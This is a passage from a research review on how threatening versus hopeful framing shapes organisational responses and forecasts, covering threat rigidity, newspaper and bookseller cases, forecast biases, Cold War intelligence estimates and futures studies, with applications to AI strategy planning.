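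The 1981 paper argued that rigidity "might be functional", although Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) complain that the term has become pejorative. When a danger resembles earlier ones, the practised response may be right. A hospital facing a bad flu season should probably do what worked last winter. Rigidity makes things worse when conditions have changed so much that the old lessons no longer apply. AI is such a case if Yudkowsky is right that methods which work on weak AI systems will fail on powerful ones.

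The effect on a group also depends on where its members think the threat comes from and whether they expect to win. If they blame an outside cause and expect to win, the prediction is that they unite, support their leaders and ignore unusual proposals. If they blame their own failings or expect to lose, the prediction is that they argue more and trust their leaders less. So the staff of an AI company that has fallen behind might think more alike if they blame a rival, and less alike if they blame their own management. People who imagined failure in the online premortem studies mostly blamed outside causes, and doing so in a company could make dissent harder.

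### Eight newspapers go online

The best-known field study of these effects is Clark Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005). Gilbert used 62 interviews, company documents and direct observation to examine how eight newspapers responded to digital publishing.

Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether threats make organisations act or freeze. Gilbert argued that they can do both, because "rigidity" covers two separate failures. Resource rigidity is a failure to change what an organisation spends money on, and routine rigidity is a failure to change how it uses that money. According to ESCP business school's digest of later research, *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, Gilbert concluded that seeing a threat was necessary and sufficient to overcome resource rigidity but made routine rigidity worse.

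At the newspapers, managers had little reason to divert money from a profitable printed product to a small and uncertain online one. They invested heavily once they believed digital publishing threatened the main business. But the same belief led senior managers to take control of the new venture, allow fewer experiments and rely on the staff and skills they already had. As a result, a newspaper could spend a lot on the internet and still get a website much like the printed paper.

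Some of the newspapers avoided this. They involved outsiders in deciding how to respond, which made them more likely to set up the online business as a separate unit. People in that unit had no printed paper to defend, so they could treat the internet as an opportunity and experiment with it. The parent company was still worried enough to keep funding the unit. These companies therefore had both frames, a fearful one among the people who controlled the budget and a hopeful one among those who designed the product.

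This explanation fits the cases well, but there were only eight, and nobody assigned the frames at random. Having the most to lose may by itself have made managers at some newspapers both more alarmed and more willing to spend. Newspapers that were willing to listen to outsiders may also have been more open to experiments from the start.

### Expected losses and a sense of control

The entry *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* in FORRT's database of replications lists one attempt to replicate Gilbert's study, with a mixed outcome. In that attempt, *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021) followed companies in German book retailing and European mobile telecoms over time and found "important anomalies" that a simple contrast between threat and opportunity could not explain.

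Researchers have split the contrast between threat and opportunity into two questions. The first is whether managers expect to lose or gain from the change, and the second is how far they feel able to control what happens. A bookseller might expect online shops to take its customers but feel able to win them back, while another might expect the same loss and feel helpless.

König and colleagues concluded that managers committed money in response to an imminent loss only when they felt moderately in control. They may think spending is pointless if they feel helpless and unnecessary if they feel safe. Managers could also commit money in response to a possible gain, at least when they thought the change especially important and felt strongly in control of it. If that is right, seeing a threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for overcoming resource rigidity, contrary to Gilbert's view. Routine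 rigidity could get worse when managers expected a loss and felt little control. The replication did support setting up separate units, which developed their own identity and gave their staff a sense of both gain and control.

Suppose two advisers warn a government about AI. One says that AI will probably cause a disaster and that no policy can prevent it, while the other gives the same probability but describes a safeguard that would halve it. Both warnings are alarming, but König and colleagues' theory suggests that only the second is likely to get money for a response. They developed the theory from the cases they were trying to explain, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

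*Discerning threats and opportunities* describes two studies of how managers label issues as threats or opportunities. The first identified the characteristics that managers associate with each label. The second, an experiment, showed that an issue's characteristics lead managers to see it as one or the other. An executive who renames a problem "an opportunity" may therefore persuade nobody unless the staff can also see something to gain and a way to gain it.

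A hopeful frame is also not simply the reverse of a fearful one. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* (Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber, 2001) tested whether threats and opportunities lead organisations to act differently, and whether an organisation's characteristics alter the effect. Earlier research had correctly predicted the effects of threats, including those that depended on the type of organisation, but not the effects of opportunities. Knowing how a company reacts to a threat therefore gives little guidance about how it would react to an opportunity.

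### Should the new work be separate?

The American booksellers Barnes & Noble and Borders provide a counterexample to Gilbert's advice about separate units. IESE Insight's *How did Barnes & Noble survive the threat of Amazon?* describes research on how they responded to online bookselling between 1996 and 2011. Both saw Amazon as a major threat and invested in selling online. Barnes & Noble combined its online and shop businesses, for example by merging their inventories and linking staff incentives to both kinds of sales. Borders ran online sales as a side project, eventually handed them over to Amazon, and declared bankruptcy in 2011.

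The researchers analysed shareholder letters, speeches and interviews, and attributed much of the difference to how the chief executives talked. For more than a decade, the head of Barnes & Noble spoke enthusiastically about the internet as an opportunity, set out concrete plans and described a role for staff and customers, while the message from Borders was vaguer.

Two companies are too few to tell whether the talk or the merged inventory mattered more, or whether either did. It is also easier to sound enthusiastic about a plan that is working. Borders is a poor test of Gilbert's idea because its online business was a neglected sideline, whereas the separate units in Gilbert's study had money and the freedom to experiment. But the comparison shows that separation isn't enough by itself.

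### When managers and the public react differently

Experiments can vary the threat while keeping the rest of a problem the same. Two well-known theories make opposite predictions about the results. Threat rigidity implies that managers under threat will stick to what they know. Prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of decisions under uncertainty, implies that people take more risks when they expect losses, so a threat should make managers more willing to gamble on something new.

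*How the Past and the Present Shape Decisions for the Future* (Zürn, Buder and Unfried, 2023) compared 400 top managers from large companies with 400 members of the general public and 400 people who had some management experience. Participants decided whether a company should innovate. In the opportunity version, innovation could bring a large payoff or nothing, while refusing brought a safe, medium-sized one. The threat version turned the same numbers into losses. Less experienced people innovated more under threat, as prospect theory predicts, but the top managers innovated much less.

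In *Market disruption, innovation, and uncertainty* (2024), a draft paper by the same three researchers, members of the public behaved more like the managers. They read six short business scenarios, each with a threatening and a promising version.

| Participants | Type of choice | Innovation under threat, compared with opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Less experienced people (2023) | Stated payoffs, which participants shared | More |
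| Top managers (2023) | Stated payoffs, which participants shared | Much less |
| 150 members of the public (2024) | Imaginary business scenarios | Less (65% against 72%) |
| 149 other members of the public (2024) | The same scenarios, after rating pride and regret | Less (58% against 77%) |

The draft paper says there is no prior reason to expect professionals to respond differently, but the 2023 results are one. Stating the payoffs may have made ordinary people treat the decision as a gamble, much as the lives-lost version of the pandemic problem made gambling more attractive in Lu and colleagues' study. Top managers may have responded to the word "threat" with habits from their jobs. Either way, a test on the public cannot show how executives will react.

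Zürn and colleagues suggest that regret helps explain the caution, since people expected to feel worse about a failed innovation when the company was under threat. But their own analysis provides little support for this explanation, because controlling for regret reduced the estimated effect of threat only from 0.926 to 0.901, or by less than 3%. None of these experiments shows that the cautious choice was wrong, and a company in trouble may have good reasons not to bet on an unproven product.

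### Threatened people who changed their minds too often

The strongest evidence against rigidity comes from a virtual reality experiment. Laycock, Schofield and McCall (2024), in *The effects of threat on complex decision-making*, put 100 people through a simulated building with four doors in every room. Half were told a story about escaping as the building collapsed, and rode down in a lift past fire, smoke and cracking glass. The other half had to leave an ordinary office building. Each door moved the person forwards and sometimes back. Two doors offered bigger gains but led to larger losses over time, so the other two were better in the long run. Participants had to learn this over 100 choices.

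The payoffs were the same in both versions, so the comparison isolates framing better than most of the research on organisations does. However, the threatening version also had darker rooms and alarming sounds. It frightened people more and raised their heart rates, but did not change how much they sweated.

People chose the better doors about 50 times out of 100 in the calm version and about 43 times in the threatening version. The calm group improved on its early choices by the second set of 20 doors, while the threatened group took until the fourth. So threat slowed learning, which fits the idea that frightened people take in less information.

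Laycock and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the choices and found that threatened people were more influenced by recent rewards and switched doors more often, rather than sticking with one. They found no detectable difference in sensitivity to losses. The evidence about switching is weaker than the evidence about rewards, because its range of plausible differences only just excludes zero.

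*Complex Decision-Making Under Threat* (Laycock, 2025), a doctoral thesis, reports a further experiment, using a task in which the best choice could change. Threatened people adjusted their beliefs more after each result and were more likely to choose whatever currently looked best. Laycock concludes that, "contrary to the notion of threat rigidity", threat makes people more responsive to rewards, and that the effect on performance can depend on the situation. Adjusting quickly helps when conditions have changed, but does harm when a bad result was only bad luck.

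These findings count against a simple version of the hypothesis, but they don't refute Gilbert. The door task was new to everyone, so nobody had a practised response, whereas the newspapers had been printing for decades. Threat might make people fall back on their habits when they have them and chase the latest result when they don't. An alarmed AI company could make both mistakes, by keeping its usual approval process while dropping promising lines of safety research in response to each month's news.

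Fear of being judged may affect people differently from fear of danger. The thesis also examines military training and suggests that being evaluated can make people less willing to engage with complex problems, although training designed to help them learn can reduce this risk. A strategist who is calm about AI may still avoid a difficult question because a superior will judge the answer.

Evidence from groups points more towards rigidity. *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* reports three studies of people who disagreed while making a joint decision. Those who experienced the situation as a threat, rather than a challenge, held more firmly to their first opinions and processed information with more bias. This complicates Crawford's finding that groups told to challenge every idea kept adding new ones after a threatening briefing. Strategy teams have to give up positions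 as well as add ideas, and giving up a position is harder.

### How well has anyone tested the theory?

DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on threat rigidity in *Old Habits Die Hard*, published in the *Journal of Management*. They found that the theory is popular in many fields, but researchers have often strayed from its assumptions and core arguments and done little to develop it. They ask future researchers to identify which kinds of threat produce rigidity and under what conditions, and to follow its effects over time and between individuals, groups and organisations.

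An AI planner would need answers to the same questions. A competitor's new product, a hostile regulator and a possible catastrophe in ten years are all threats, but the companies described here could already see the danger to their sales. Nobody knows whether a distant danger to the whole world affects an organisation in the same way. It may be too remote to make a company commit money, or the company may see it mainly as a threat to its reputation.

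The hypothesis is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a forecast of what an alarmed organisation will do. Gilbert's distinction is the most useful item on the checklist, because a planner can easily mistake a larger budget for a better response.

### Larger budgets and narrower methods

Suppose a government agency spends £10 million a year on AI safety, with 30% going to methods it has not used before. After a frightening incident, ministers triple the budget, but senior officials take over the decisions and the share for new methods falls to 10%. The agency still spends £3 million on new methods, and the extra £20 million all goes to methods it already used. Whether that is a good result depends on whether the existing methods work on the new danger, so the agency should track its budget and its range of methods separately.

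The narrowing could also happen after people have had their ideas. Halinski (2023), in *Creativity during threat to organizational survival*, argues that when a company's survival is at risk, managers give better performance ratings to employees who suggest small adaptations and worse ones to those who suggest radical changes. If so, a team working under a fearful frame could still have original ideas but end up with a conventional strategy, because managers would reject the original proposals.

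An organisation that wants the money without the narrowing could copy the newspapers that avoided it. It could use the danger to justify the budget, bring in outsiders before deciding how to spend it, and give part of it to a separate unit that is free to experiment. But separation is a bigger problem for AI safety than it was for the newspapers. An online news service could succeed without changing the printed paper, whereas a new safety method helps only once the people building the main AI systems adopt it.

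## Do official and company forecasts err towards hope or fear?

The newspapers Gilbert studied were right to see the internet as a threat. Other organisations have armed themselves against dangers that turned out to be small, or planned spending around growth that never came. Forecasts with known outcomes show how professionals make both mistakes, and some give clues about whether mood is the cause.

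### Stock analysts in happy and sad weeks

Stock analysts predict how much a company will earn in a year and soon find out whether they were right. Chang and Hsu (2016), in *Mood and Analyst Optimism and Accuracy*, examined about two million such forecasts for US companies from 1983 to 2014. They couldn't ask the analysts how they felt, so they assumed that analysts were happier in the weeks ending with Thanksgiving, Christmas or New Year's Day, and sadder on the day of a disaster that killed at least 100 people and for five days afterwards. They left out terrorist attacks and disasters with large economic costs because these could have changed companies' earnings.

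The table gives the results in cents of earnings for a share worth $100.

| | Average | Change in holiday weeks | Change after disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism (forecast minus actual earnings) | 72 | +12.1 | −11.5 |
| Size of the error, in either direction | 184 | +34.1 | −18.9 |

In holiday weeks, analysts' optimism rose by 16.8% of its average and their error by 18.5% of its average. After disasters, analysts were gloomier and more accurate, especially those who lived in the affected states.

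Gloom could help here partly because the analysts started out too optimistic, much as fear can help a complacent organisation, but that can't be the whole explanation. The median forecast was only about 2 cents too high, and a minority of very optimistic forecasts pulled the average above that. If disasters had lowered every forecast by 11.5 cents, only those more than about 6 cents too high would have improved, and at least half would have got worse. The gain in accuracy also remained after Chang and Hsu adjusted for how optimistic each forecast was. They suggest that people in a bad mood process information more carefully, though nobody observed how the analysts worked.

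The calendar is also an imperfect measure of mood. Analysts may be distracted before a holiday. Chang and Hsu found evidence against this, since the number of forecasts rose with the number of news stories about as much before holidays as in other weeks, but an analyst can issue a forecast on time without thinking hard about it. In recessions, holiday forecasts were 65 cents more pessimistic than others. Chang and Hsu expected recessions to weaken the holiday effect, but low mood at Christmas seems unlikely to cause such a large reversal, and the data cover only three recessions.

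If the mood explanation is right, a disaster in the news removed only about a sixth of the average optimism. Something else must have caused most of the rest. Chang and Hsu mention the possibility that analysts publish flattering forecasts to keep access to company managers.

### Growth that never came

Governments' economic and budget forecasts also tend to be too hopeful. In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, Frankel (2011) compared the forecasts of 33 governments with what happened. On average, the governments overestimated both economic growth and their budget balances, and the errors were larger for forecasts further ahead.

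| Years ahead | Growth forecast too high by (percentage points) | Budget balance forecast too high by (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Much of the budget error comes from the growth error. Frankel found that when growth was one percentage point lower than forecast, the budget balance was worse by about half a percent of GDP. Overestimating growth by 1.8 points would therefore account for about 0.9 of the 1.5 points in the bottom row.

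In forecasts made three years ahead, the American and British governments overestimated their budget balances by about 3% of GDP. Their actual deficits were roughly that size, so they were in effect forecasting balanced budgets. In 2001 the White House expected surpluses totalling nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped it persuade Congress to approve tax cuts and new spending. The ten-year outlook soon became a deficit of about $5 trillion.

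The recession of 2008–09 probably makes these averages look worse, since few forecasters of any kind saw it coming. But it doesn't explain why some governments were much more optimistic than others. Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, and their forecasts were more biased than those of other countries. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most euro countries forecast deficits below the limit every year until the crisis of 2010, even when their actual deficits were above it.

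Canada, by contrast, overestimated its deficits from 1994 to 2004, perhaps to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target. Both Canada and the euro countries had targets, so targets alone don't make forecasts optimistic. One possible reason is that European governments could appear to comply by publishing an optimistic forecast, while Canada's government worried more about the actual result.

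### Correcting a hopeful plan with past results

Large construction projects have a similar record. In 2002 the Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was 28%.

Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, describes the usual psychological explanation. Planners take an "inside view", thinking about the particular steps of their own project and imagining that events will go more simply and smoothly than they do in real life. Reference class forecasting makes them take an "outside view", treating the project as one of a group of similar projects with known results.

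Suppose an AI company expects to finish a new system for monitoring its models in ten months. It divides the actual time by the predicted time for each of its last ten similar projects. The ratios, from smallest to largest, are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.6. The median is 1.35, so the company should expect the new system to take about 13.5 months. Eight of the ten projects took no more than 1.7 times as long as predicted, so the company should allow 17 months if it wants to be about 80% sure of meeting its deadline.

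Reference class forecasting requires an explicit calculation, because vaguely knowing that one is usually late isn't enough, but nobody has to feel gloomier or imagine a failure. In two of Friesdorf's studies, with 322 people, participants said they usually finished projects slightly later than they had predicted, but this awareness did not make their next predictions less optimistic. In four further studies, with 1,425 people, some participants used reference class forecasting for their own projects, and it reduced the optimistic bias in three of the studies.

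The hardest part is choosing which class of past projects to use for comparison. The company could compare its monitoring system with ordinary software projects or with safety research, and someone who wants the project approved may prefer whichever gives the earlier date. There may be no good class for something without close precedents, such as an AI system more capable than any human.

### The missile gap

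The best-known forecasts that erred towards fear are military ones. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was getting far ahead in missiles that could reach the United States. John F. Kennedy used this "missile gap" in his 1958 Senate campaign and his presidential campaign, according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

The table shows how many launchers American agencies thought the Soviet Union had or would have. The 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The September 1961 figures come from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a joint estimate by the intelligence agencies, and the last row comes from another, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963).

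| Source of the estimate | Launchers in 1961 | Launchers in 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force's dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Joint estimate, October 1963 | – | 105–120 |

The 1963 document also reports that the Soviet Union had deployed only four launchers for its first type of intercontinental missile. The next type was not ready in 1961, so the Soviet Union probably had no more than a handful of launchers that year, not counting those at the test site. By September 1961, the agencies' joint forecast for 1963 was about right, but the Air Force's was still more than double the actual number.

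The order of the 1960 estimates fits the agencies' interests. The Air Force wanted money for its own missiles and bombers, and the Army and Navy were competing with it for the defence budget. But these interests don't explain why all the estimates were too high. In an earlier *National Intelligence Estimate*, the Army and Navy had expected about 140 Soviet missiles by mid-1961. The State Department's intelligence office, which had no weapons to buy, had expected closer to 200.

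Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates, offers a simpler explanation in a 1986 interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. American spy planes could not search enough of the Soviet Union to show how large its missile force was, and satellites could not do so until 1961. Soviet propaganda also encouraged people to believe that the force was large.

The timing also counts against fear as the main cause. The estimate fell sharply in September 1961 because the evidence had changed, even though East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall only weeks earlier and Americans had more reason to be afraid. In the same document, the agencies concluded that the Soviet Union wanted more medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe, than they had previously thought. If fear had been driving the estimates, the agencies would probably have exaggerated the numbers of both kinds of missile.

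In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, approved an exercise that resembled the two-team experiment described at the start. The CIA's own analysts and a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, separately assessed the Soviet threat using the same secret intelligence. Team B concluded that the CIA had been underestimating the threat. It forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as it actually had. Team B also found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new way of detecting American submarines, but suggested it might already be using one.

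The organisers chose Team B's members for their darker view of the Soviet Union. We therefore can't tell from the exercise whether a fearful assignment makes people overestimate threats or whether these experts would have done so anyway.

### Are intelligence forecasts usually alarmist?

Famous failures are a poor guide to how agencies usually perform, because historians pay less attention to estimates that were about right. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability, such as a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch a war within six months.

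The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their main fault was underconfidence: the probabilities were too close to 50%. On average, they differed by 12.7 percentage points from how often the events actually happened. Mandel and Barnes reduced this gap to 4.6 points by making the forecasts more extreme, for example changing every 75% to 90% and every 25% to 10%. Underconfidence was greater on questions that mattered more to policymakers, perhaps because analysts must defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers.

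Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts that were too vague to score, but the results were still good when they added them back and treated them as 50% guesses. The questions may also have been easy. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely", and again found good accuracy and some underconfidence. It found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the accuracy.

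Forecasters can be underconfident without being fearful, or overconfident without being optimistic. The Canadian analysts' average probability also almost exactly matched the share of events that happened, so they did not overpredict events in general. But they could have had the same average if they overestimated every danger and underestimated every welcome event. Mandel and Barnes did not score good and bad news separately, which would have shown whether the analysts were alarmist.

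*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) comes closer to testing this because it concerns a single danger. It examines nearly 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether other countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Close to 80% of the testable assessments were correct. Accuracy rose from very low in the late 1950s to very high in the 1960s, which the paper attributes to learning from early failures. The improvement came during some of the most frightening years of the Cold War, so fear evidently did not prevent it.

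Officials do much worse when they answer quickly and alone. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They estimated the chances that statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

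Unlike the Canadian analysts, these officials were overconfident. But they were answering a survey, whereas managers and colleagues had reviewed the Canadian forecasts. The officials were also more inclined to believe false statements than to reject true ones. Friedman suggests this tendency could contribute both to exaggerating threats and to overconfidence about winning wars.

If so, the way a question is posed could make the same team seem either fearful or hopeful. The team might give too high a number when asked how likely a disaster is, and also when asked how likely its plan is to prevent the disaster. To check for this, some members could estimate the chance of success and others the chance of failure. The two averages should add up to about 100%, and a much larger total would show that the estimates are too high.

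### Feelings or incentives?

The finance ministries and the Air Force both had something to gain from their errors. A government with an optimistic forecast can postpone unpopular spending cuts, and an air force that reports a large enemy arsenal can ask for more weapons. These incentives would exist whatever mood the staff were in. Flyvbjerg and colleagues similarly concluded that promoters of transport projects had deliberately understated costs to get the projects approved.

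To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases in which one changes and the other doesn't. The stock analysts are one such case. Their incentives were probably much the same just before and after a distant flood or heatwave, so the change in their forecasts is some evidence that mood matters, though only a little.

Evidence from the euro countries suggests that incentives bias forecasts. General cheerfulness might make a government expect a smaller deficit, but it wouldn't explain why so many deficit forecasts were below 3%, as the rule required. In Chile, institutions created in 2000 protect official forecasts from political pressure, and Frankel found that those forecasts were not too optimistic even in booms. Frankel also cites research showing that Japan's official growth forecasts were 0.7 percentage points too high 16 months ahead, and less accurate than private ones. But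 government forecasts in general were most biased during booms, which would also fit an explanation based on mood, because good times may make officials hopeful.

For a better test, researchers could ask the same officials for both an official forecast and a confidential one, with a bonus if the confidential one proves accurate. If the official forecast were more optimistic, incentives would be the likely cause, but if both were equally optimistic, the officials would probably believe what they publish. Researchers could also randomly assign officials to hopeful or fearful briefings before the confidential forecast, to measure how much framing changes it.

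However, even sincere beliefs can depend on incentives. An air force may promote officers who honestly see large threats, and a ministry may promote economists who honestly expect growth. The two-forecast test would miss this, so it would also help to compare the officials' forecasts with those of outsiders who have the same information but nothing to gain.

AI organisations face similar pressures. A company raising money benefits if investors expect rapid progress and safe products, while an organisation that seeks donations for preventing disasters benefits if donors expect danger. If these incentives slant their forecasts, changing the mood or framing of a planning workshop will probably not help much. AI organisations could follow Chile's example and give the forecasting to people whose jobs and budgets don't depend on the answer.

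## What does the history of futures studies show?

Futures studies, a field that took shape after the Second World War, usually looks decades ahead, as AI strategists often have to. Finance ministries and intelligence agencies mostly forecast a few years ahead. The best-known works in futures studies range from very hopeful to terrifying, and many are now old enough to check, which allows a rough comparison between a forecast's tone and its quality.

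### Polak's hopeful civilisations

Fred Polak, a Dutch sociologist, made the field's boldest claim for hope in a book published in Dutch in 1955 and in English in 1961. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Polak, Fred*, he tried to show that positive images of the future came before and alongside every great transformation of Western society, from classical Greece to parliamentary democracy. He thought these images guided people and motivated them to change things, and that a culture would not last long once its image of the future began to decay.

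If Polak was right, a hopeful vision can be worth having even when it is a poor forecast. But the historical pattern he describes could also arise because people in a flourishing society have good reasons to be hopeful. In *The image of the future*, Polak says he takes the existence of such images as given and traces their effects, leaving aside how people came to form them. His argument depends on how they formed, because if prosperity produces hope, history would look much the same even if hope had no effect.

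Polak also started from periods of success. A fair test would include hopeful societies that did badly, such as the early Soviet Union, where official visions of the future were very hopeful and millions died of famine. Researchers could have people who don't know what happened next rate the hopefulness of books and speeches from many countries, then check whether the more hopeful countries did better than others that were equally prosperous at the time. This might work for countries over decades, but there have been too few civilisations to test Polak's claim about them.

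### From nuclear war to the year 2000

Herman Kahn worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he argued that planners should think through what would happen if deterrence failed. One table lists seven possible outcomes for the United States, from 2 million deaths and one year of economic recovery to 160 million deaths and a century of recovery. No nuclear war followed, so nobody can check these estimates against real outcomes. Many readers found the table monstrous, but it presented several possible outcomes instead of a single picture of the end of the world, and a government could use it to ask which policies would make the milder ones more likely.

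Kahn then became much more cheerful. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?") (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

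Whether 45% is good depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. This could mean that they expected 90–95 of the innovations to happen, or only that they thought most of them were more likely than not. Muehlhauser favours the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, so the odds of each could be as high as five to one, or 83%, and the first hundred must have been more likely than that.

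This confidence led to a poor Brier score, a measure of forecast error on which lower is better. If Kahn and Wiener gave every item a 90% chance and 45% of them happened, their score was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Even if "great likelihood" meant only 65%, the score would be about 0.29. Muehlhauser cautions that many of the forecasts were vague, that nobody asked other experts at the time for comparison, and that Kahn and Wiener denied that the book was an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

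The errors were uneven across technologies. Three of the four best-rated forecasts concerned computers or communications, such as "pervasive business use of computers". The four worst were cheap missile defence, mining and excavation with nuclear explosives, and human hibernation, which the list included twice. The economist John Kay found the same imbalance. His *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) argues that anyone in 1966 who projected the historic pace of change would have expected far more progress than happened in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. Other forecasts failed because people did not want the product. Kay notes that automated grocery stores were technically feasible, but shoppers weren't interested.

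*Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on reading many old predictions, gives a similar impression of futurists in general. They judge what is technically feasible better than most educated people of their time, but expect it too soon and have little idea of its long-term social effects. A list of inventions like Kahn and Wiener's also leaves out political and economic shocks.

### Two kinds of gloomy forecast

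Frightening forecasts from the same period could be just as overconfident. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes one example. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to past population figures, and the curve reached infinity on that date. Their formula puts the population in year *t* at about 179 billion divided by (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, when the true figure was 5.3 billion, and 10.9 billion for 2010, when the true figure was about 7 billion. The curve did well for thirty years and then failed badly because people had begun to have fewer children.

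In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever emergency programmes governments started, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. There were terrible famines in that decade, but they killed far fewer people than he forecast, and the death rate fell. Defenders of a failed warning often argue, as Hans Jonas did, that it led people to prevent the disaster, but Ehrlich had ruled out that defence by saying it was too late to prevent the famines.

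False alarms can also do harm. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) criticises a tribute in a leading scientific journal for leaving out Ehrlich's support for coercive sterilisation in India. A planner who is certain of disaster may accept measures that nobody would accept if the chance of disaster were 10%.

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) is just as gloomy in tone, but its forecast is conditional. The Club of Rome, a group of scientists, industrialists and officials, arranged for a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to build a computer model of the world. The team concluded that if growth in population, industry, pollution, food production and resource use continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the most probable result would be a sudden decline in population and industry.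 It also concluded that people could change these trends and reach a stable state that met everyone's basic needs, and that their chances would be better the sooner they started.

The model, World3, links population, industrial capital, food, natural resources and pollution. Population and capital tend to grow exponentially, because more people have more children, and more factories produce more to invest. Land and resources are limited, and the effects of pollution are delayed. Meadows and colleagues illustrate the danger with a water lily that doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in 30 days. On day 29 it covers only half the pond, so an owner who waits until then has one day to act.

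The team ran the model under different assumptions. The table describes four of the twelve scenarios, based on the summary in *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023).

| Scenario | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | No major change | Collapse as resources run short |
| Double resources | Twice the non-renewable resources, and recycling | Collapse from pollution |
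| Comprehensive technology | Much less pollution, higher crop yields, record efficiency | Population levels off; some steep declines near 2100 |
| Stabilised world | Population, industry and resource use hold steady | No collapse |

No scenario in the table shows a collapse by 2000, although many people remember *The Limits to Growth* as a failed prediction of one. Meadows and colleagues wrote that their work was prediction "only in the most limited sense of the word", because they wanted to know the general shape of the curves rather than their exact values.

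### What the optimists objected to

The most careful reply came from the University of Sussex in England, where 13 researchers wrote a critique that, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*, is longer than the book it criticises. They published it in 1973 as *Thinking about the Future*, and a reprint for readers abroad was titled *Models of Doom*. The new title changed the book's tone but not its analysis, since both editions had the same 14 chapters.

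*Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (MacNeil, 2025) describes the dispute in detail, though with little sympathy for the Sussex side. The two groups disagreed mainly about technology. World3 included some improvements, such as better farming and birth control, and let users switch on others, such as pollution control, in a chosen year. The Sussex group thought societies would keep adapting on their own. They found that adding continuous technical progress to the model postponed the catastrophes indefinitely. The MIT team replied that putting "exponential technologies" into the equations would unsurprisingly produce exponential growth. They thought new technology arrived late, cost money and sometimes did harm.

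The geographer David Harvey attributed the difference to one team's pessimism and the other's optimism. That is partly right, but both teams had written down the assumption that divided them, so other people could collect evidence on it, which they could not have done with a general feeling about the future. The teams also agreed on more than their reputations suggest. The Sussex researchers accepted that physical limits exist. The psychologist Marie Jahoda, who chaired their project, worried that *The Limits to Growth* might paralyse decision makers, but also that her own team's criticism might persuade them to relax.

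Each side made mistakes that don't fit its label. The MIT team expected the world to have 7 billion people by 2002, but it had about 6.3 billion. According to MacNeil, William Page of the Sussex group thought the MIT figure would prove too low, so the supposed optimists made the gloomier error on this point.

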